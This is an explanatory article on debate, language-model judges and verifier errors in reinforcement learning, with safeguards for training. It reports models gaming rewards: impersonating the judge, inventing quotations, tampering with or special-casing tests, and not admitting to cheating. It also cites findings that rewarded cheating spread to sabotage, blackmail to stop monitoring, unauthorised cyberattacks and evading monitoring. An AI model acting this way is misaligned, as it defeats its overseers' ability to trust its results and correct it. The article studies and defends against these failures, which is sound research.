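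Without the ability to run code, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected 87% of 479 faulty programs but found a working counterexample for only 17%, so most of its rejections were unproven. When it could run code, it found counterexamples for 41% but rejected only 72%. The counterexample rate is a better measure of the model's skill than the rejection rate, because every program in the set was faulty and a judge that rejected everything would have had perfect accuracy.

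### The audit in order

The organisers first run the checker on a sample of answers like those the judge will see in practice, and hide the results. The sample must include right answers, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would look perfect. It also needs plenty of wrong answers to give a precise estimate of the false acceptance rate. If the judge accepts 18 of 60 wrong answers, the estimated rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 43%. With 240 wrong answers and the same share accepted, the range narrows to between 25% and 36%.

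Someone should also manually review cases where the judge and the checker disagree, because the checker may be wrong, as it often was on BigCodeBench. Deng and colleagues found counterexamples to two programs that had passed the official tests. The organisers should include the most persuasive wrong arguments they can produce, because the New York researchers could not get their models to lie well.

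The next step is to compare the critic and the judge as classifiers. The judge marks each answer right or wrong without reading any speeches, the critic marks the same answers, and the organisers calculate macro-F1 for both. If the critic isn't clearly ahead, Elasky and colleagues consider debate unlikely to help, even with more rounds. A stronger critic, or one that can run code, might change that. The organisers need to repeat the comparison after any change to the models or their instructions.

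A critic's lead is useful only if the judge checks objections, so the organisers then read a sample of verdicts to see where the judge worked something out for itself and where it only restated what a debater had said. For code, they can automate part of this. Whenever the judge states what the code prints for a certain input, a script can run the code on that input and compare the output. This would have exposed the imaginary rule for n = 0. The organisers can also plant false objections and count how many the judge accepts.

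If the judge rarely checks, better instructions may help. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge, before it rules, to name the strongest check that would distinguish the two sides' accounts. They also suggest rewarding critics for testable objections and letting them agree when they find no fault.

The last step is to choose a rule for when the judge should decline to decide. The table compares three rules on an invented example of 1,000 programs, 300 of them wrong. The critic objects to 210 of the wrong programs and 35 of the right ones, and finds a valid failing input for 150 of the wrong ones.

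| Rule | Programs accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Right programs rejected | Programs left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject whenever the critic objects | 755 | 90 (11.9%) | 35 | 0 |
| Reject only if there is a valid failing input | 850 | 150 (17.6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reject if there is a valid failing input, and decline if the critic objects without one | 755 | 90 (11.9%) | 0 | 95 |

A judge that declines to rule rejects no right programs and accepts no additional wrong ones, but someone has to resolve the 95 undecided cases by reading them or by searching longer for a failing input. Declining also doesn't help with the 90 wrong programs that the critic never objected to.

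Organisers who use such a rule need to report how many cases it left undecided and how hard those cases were. The rule that Aly and colleagues tested kept 62.5% of the easy comparisons but only 37.9% of the hard ones, so overall accuracy improved partly because the remaining comparisons were easier.

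## Training debaters on a checker's verdict or a model's

An audit measures how often a judge errs on the answers a model gives now, but training makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the judge reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, training will make that kind more common along with the right ones.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states the problem formally. A checker gives a reward of 1 when it accepts an answer and 0 when it doesn't, so training maximises the chance of acceptance. For a checker that never rejects a right answer, this chance has two parts:

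chance of acceptance = chance of a right answer + chance of a wrong answer that the checker accepts.

A program that passes the tests earns the same reward whether it is correct or merely stores the expected answers. Suppose a model writes correct programs 20% of the time, programs that store the answers 4% of the time, and programs that fail the tests the other 76%. The tests accept 4 of every 80 wrong programs, a false acceptance rate of 5%. If training eliminates the failing programs and keeps the other two kinds in the same ratio, one program in six will be wrong. The same tests will accept all of these wrong programs, so the false acceptance rate will be 100%.

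The ratio may change. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives two rival accounts, one in which a model only keeps the bad habits it started with and another in which training amplifies them. It attributes both outcomes to the model's use of the same parameters for every problem. Whatever succeeds on one problem, whether a trick or an honest method, can therefore become more likely on the next.

Random errors are less dangerous than systematic ones because they don't favour any particular behaviour. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites arithmetic experiments in which systematic false acceptances, unlike random ones, caused problems ranging from stalled progress to collapse. The damage depended on the pattern of errors, not on the overall rate.

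Even systematic errors do harm only if the model finds them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such experiments, lists one in which gaps in unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. In another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the wrong answers the judge accepted were empty.

### Google DeepMind's four conditions

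In an experiment published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a checker and a model as sources of reward on the same problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and froze the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so it could not learn from its mistakes. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the researchers used half for training and half for testing.

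The judge got 66.7% of the test problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers intended this, to imitate a future in which an older model supervises a newer and more capable one.

They compared four sources of reward:

- Judge alone: a proposer, Alice, writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
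- Critic added: a critic, Bob, writes a short objection before the judge decides.
- Rebuttal added: Alice replies to Bob before the judge decides.
- Answer checker: a program compares Alice's final answer with the reference answer.

The same model played Alice and Bob with different instructions and learned from both roles. Each could reason privately before writing. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

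Kenton and colleagues report these peak accuracies on the test problems:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 71.74% | 3 |
| Critic added | 74.74% | 73.69% | 4 |
| Answer checker | 77.30% | 75.85% | 1 |

The checker led the judge alone by 4.67 points, and adding a critic recovered 2.11 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%.

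That percentage is much less certain than the accuracies themselves. If the true peak with a critic were 73.69%, the lower end of its interval, and the other two figures were exact, the critic would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if several attempts at the same problem were independent. Only one training run used the answer checker.

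Comparing peak accuracy also makes the judge-only condition look better than it is. Its accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising, and the researchers could find the peak only because they had the reference answers. Without those answers, nobody would know when to stop training. With a critic, accuracy took longer to peak but then stayed near its peak, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important in practice than the extra two points.

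### How the judge lost touch with the truth

To follow the judge's reliability during training, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let a be the number of right answers that the judge accepts, b the right answers it rejects, c the wrong answers it accepts, and d the wrong answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. The table applies the formula to two invented stages of training, each with 1,000 answers, 700 of them right.

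| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 630 | 690 |
| Right answers rejected | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 90 | 240 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 210 | 60 |
| Average reward | 72% | 93% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The model doesn't solve more problems in the later stage, but its reward rises by 21 points because it has become better at getting the judge to accept its answers.

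The judge-only condition followed this pattern, and the reward rose as the MCC steadily fell. Alice learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob, although this condition had no Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

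With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice didn't develop the impersonation trick. She still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the critic helped, but they suggest that a judge that stays accurate lets the model keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion becomes the easier way to earn rewards.

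Two simpler remedies failed. Having the judge pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it judge one at a time. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### The critic also learned to exploit the judge

Bob earned the share of the votes that Alice lost, so he gained by discrediting right answers as well as wrong ones. In early experiments without a word limit, his objections grew long, the judge sided with him on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalised objections over a set length. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

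The limit didn't make him honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. Sometimes he pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped. At other times he quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, or insisted in capital letters and bold type that the error was catastrophic. Training produced the same behaviour whether his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions or to argue against Alice as strongly as possible.

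Kenton and colleagues discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's ability to answer, so they can tolerate some dishonest objections from Bob if the rewards still push Alice towards right answers. But a word limit that prevents bluster may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle flaw, and the judge may then miss it.

A further experiment tested whether Bob could do better if his reward came from the reference answers. He learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when that was his only task, but he improved slowly when he had to get the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdict rarely changed. An answer checker has neither problem, which is a reason to use a program to decide any objection it can test.

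Bob's task was also harder because the judge ruled only on the final answer. Even after Bob exposed a bad step, the judge had to solve the problem again.

### Rebuttals helped a weaker judge

The rebuttal did not help the standard judge. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem by itself. The critic helped this weaker judge, and adding the rebuttal helped further. With both, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with only a critic.

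The speeches got worse against the weakened judge. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it saw her rebuttal. A program that verifies quotations, like the one in the experiments on science fiction stories, would have exposed Bob's inventions without a rebuttal.

The researchers also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode this instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a bad instruction is easier to unlearn than a bad habit from an earlier stage of training.

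### Why the checker's rewards carried over less well

The model earned more reward on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, and this gap was much larger with the answer checker than with the judge. When the researchers cut the training problems to a fifth, the model trained with the checker learned them faster but solved fewer new ones.

A judge rewards any wrong answer it accepts, and a trick that fools it on one problem will probably fool it on the next. Mathematical skill is more specific, since a method for counting arrangements may not help with a problem about triangles. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince the judge carries over more easily than learning to solve the problems, and warn that a few exploitable tasks could therefore have an outsized effect on a model.

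The model trained on the checker still had the highest accuracy on new problems, despite the larger gap.

### When critics learn to mislead the judge

In a concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, the same training runs produced more accurate proposers and less reliable verdicts. Both debaters were a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They worked on the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended between the levels reached with the judge alone and with an answer checker.

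Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. In debates where it spoke twice, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The critic took longer to mislead a stronger judge.

Training can raise a proposer's accuracy even when the judge rejects most right solutions, because it compares answers to the same problem with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution then receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Once the judge accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate, the proposer can no longer learn from its verdicts which solutions are right.

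Each condition had only one run, and the researchers had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into the judge-only ones. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) to leave room for improvement. Both experiments show, though, that a critic rewarded for winning will exploit a language-model judge unless something restrains it.

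### Choosing the best of many answers

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, used a stand-in. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger n puts more pressure on the judge without changing the model. If the pool holds N answers and an answer ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance of selecting it is

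(r ÷ N)^n − ((r − 1) ÷ N)^n.

In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1, 18% when n is 10, and 33% when n is 20. The researchers could strengthen the critic in the same way by selecting the objection that most damaged the answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used for the debaters and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for the judge. The 28 questions covered competitive programming, ARC-AGI puzzles and proofs in Lean. For each question, the researchers generated 50 answers, 50 objections to each answer, and 20 rebuttals to each objection. Each question took about 52,500 calls to Claude and cost roughly $500. Hidden tests, known solution grids and Lean determined which answers were correct, but the judge saw none of them.

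On the programming questions, selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy. On the puzzles, selecting by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Rebuttals helped further on programming and puzzles but hurt on Lean, where they increased the judge's approval of wrong proofs. Letting the proposer think for longer also helped more on Lean than adding a debate.

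Arcadia Alignment found that strengthening the critic made no measurable difference in any of the three subjects, but they regard the result as inconclusive because their estimates became noisier as the critic got stronger. The result seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with a frozen critic, which did no better than the judge alone. But best-of-n selection works on one question at a time, so a proposer cannot develop a trick that works on all of them. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to get past it. *RLAC* supports training the critic as well as the proposer when a checker validates the critic's objections.

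One of their programming examples shows why a program should test the objections. The task asks how many random steps a walker needs on average to visit every point of a branching network. The smallest network with two branches is a line of three points, with the walker starting in the middle. The proposer's formula gives 6 for this case. One critic worked through it and also got 6, but called the match a coincidence. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A second critic got 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge lowered the chance to zero.

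The true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach either end and four more on average to reach the other. The program was wrong, but so were both critics, and the judge reached the right verdict because of a mistaken calculation. Running a reference solution on that one case would have shown that the program was wrong, whichever critic had named the case.

### Cheating the tests

Putting an argument in capital letters does not change a program's verdict, but a model in training can find other ways to pass. If the tests are poorly isolated, it can alter them or the software that reports their result. It can also exploit gaps in test coverage by special-casing the tested inputs, like a leap-year program that stores the answers for three particular years.

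*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) introduces a small environment for measuring the first kind. A model can either solve a mathematics task or manipulate the tests that check it, and the researchers score test results and mathematical correctness separately. They found that models learned to cheat before reinforcement learning began, when 1% of the example solutions they first learned from contained cheating. The cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task.

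Cheating can also disappear and return. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model that can modify its checker may fail to cheat at first, go back to honest attempts, and later cheat successfully, especially when honest attempts rarely earn rewards. Seeing no cheating in the first week of training is therefore weak evidence that the checker is safe.

How often finished models cheat depends heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three companies' coding agents and found that all of them sometimes cheated, but none edited the test file on the 145 problems with clear instructions. Cheating was far more common when the instructions were ambiguous. A model may then be unable to pass honestly, because the tests require something the instructions don't mention.

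Newer models differ widely in how often they reward hack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from the security company Gray Swan of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the Astra figure comes from only 25 scenarios. According to NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. The institute also found that the models did not reliably admit it when asked, so asking a model is a poor substitute for watching what it does.

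### One set of results, three scores

In June 2026, an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showed that a model's result can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. Programs score the tasks. A model cheats, by METR's definition, when it exploits bugs in the environment or uses methods that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, in some cases by obtaining information about hidden tests or expected answers.

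METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three describe the same model behaviour. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative at this level.

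METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Whether the organisers count exploits as successes or failures also determines what the model learns in training. Counting exploits as successes rewards them. If the organisers count them as failures instead, they need a reliable way to detect them, or training will reward the exploits that are hardest to notice.

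### Does rewarded cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in coding environments that allowed cheating and found that the models also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) independently replicated the effect with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and included hints about how to cheat in its instructions.

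By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then scored worse on ten measures of misbehaviour, including framing a colleague and blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system. Models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed showed no such change, so the likely cause was the rewarded cheating rather than the programming practice.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar contrast in how often models cheat. After ordinary training on coding tasks that nobody had made easy to exploit, two models cheated on 0.5% and 6.4% of a set of impossible programming problems. After training that rewarded cheating, they cheated on 52% and 13%.

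In other experiments, learning to cheat led to less misbehaviour elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two large open models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned to cheat when trained in a more varied set of exploitable environments, but did not misbehave severely elsewhere. In August 2026, Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were exploitable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that, in simulations, this model launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

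The effect seems to have depended on whether the model believed it was being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model refused a request for help with a terrorist plot as reliably as the ordinary model did, but complied when the researchers added that they would grade its response and made the grader visible. This is narrower than the effect MacDiarmid and colleagues found, but still worrying for debate, where the debaters always know that a judge will score them.

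Changing what the model reads about cheating has had mixed results. MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, and it cheated without becoming worse in other ways. Jose and Stastny replicated this, but they mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried teaching the model the same idea before this training, using about 56,000 invented documents. Afterwards the model spoke approvingly of cheating, was quicker to learn to cheat, and misbehaved more than it would have without the documents. Closing the loopholes in the tests is more dependable when the organisers can find them.

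### Safeguards, in order

The first step is to isolate the checker from the model, because a model that can alter its checker can defeat every later safeguard that relies on it. The organisers run the model's program in a separate environment, keep the tests and expected outputs where that program cannot read or change them, and record the result outside that environment. Any attempt to reach the checker should raise an alarm even if it fails, because a successful one may follow.

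They can then attack the checker themselves before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) searches for wrong answers that a checker accepts, using only the rewards the checker returns. A model in training has the same information, so keeping the checker's source code secret offers little protection. A stricter checker identifies which of the accepted answers are wrong.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, repairs that removed equally many errors led to differences of up to 38 points in the trained model's accuracy, so fixing the most faults isn't necessarily the best use of time. The organisers should start with wrong answers that the model already sometimes gives, since training can reinforce only what the model tries.

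The second safeguard is a set of checks that never affects the reward. The organisers need a better checker as well as new problems, because in Google DeepMind's judge-only condition the model's tricks also worked on new problems, so the reward rose there too. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) has a suitable design, with a leaky evaluator that gives the rewards and a strict one that only audits, applied to 163 problems the model never trained on.

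*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* rewards a model using one of seven deliberately faulty checkers and also scores every training answer with an exact checker, to show the step at which the reward and the exact score begin to diverge. It also shows the danger of relying on one summary figure, because a model that had learned to pad its answers kept doing so when the researchers moved it to 14 public sets of rules, but its overall F1 score did not reveal this.

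A critic then looks for faults that the tests miss. If it names an input on which the code fails, an automated check can settle the objection, and the organisers can add the input to the tests. The judge rules on other objections, such as that other people couldn't maintain the code. The organisers then have to combine the test result with the judge's score so that persuading the judge can't make up for failing a test. A program that fails every test but wins 90% of the judge's votes would earn a reward of 0.45 if the two were averaged, but zero if they were multiplied.

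The critic needs its own restraints, such as a word limit or a penalty for objections that a program refutes. Instructions alone won't be enough, because Bob didn't follow his. Before a training run, it is also worth comparing the critic and the judge as classifiers, as Elasky and colleagues did for untrained debates.

Finally, the organisers monitor the gap between the average reward and accuracy on the held-out checks. The figures in this example are invented.

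| Training step | Average reward | Held-out accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 60% | 2 |
| 200 | 71% | 68% | 3 |
| 400 | 78% | 73% | 5 |
| 600 | 86% | 72% | 14 |
| 800 | 93% | 66% | 27 |

At step 600, accuracy has fallen by only one point. With 400 held-out problems, chance often moves it by about two points, which is as much as the critic gained in Google DeepMind's experiment. The gap has nearly tripled, which is a much clearer warning. The organisers should stop training, return to the copy of the model saved at step 400, and read the wrong answers that earned rewards after that step. They can then repair the checker before resuming training.

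For work that no program can check, Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the held-out checks with a more powerful model that is kept out of training. That model could share some of the training judge's weaknesses, and then the gap between their verdicts would stay small while the answers got worse. Having people examine a sample by hand would help reveal this.
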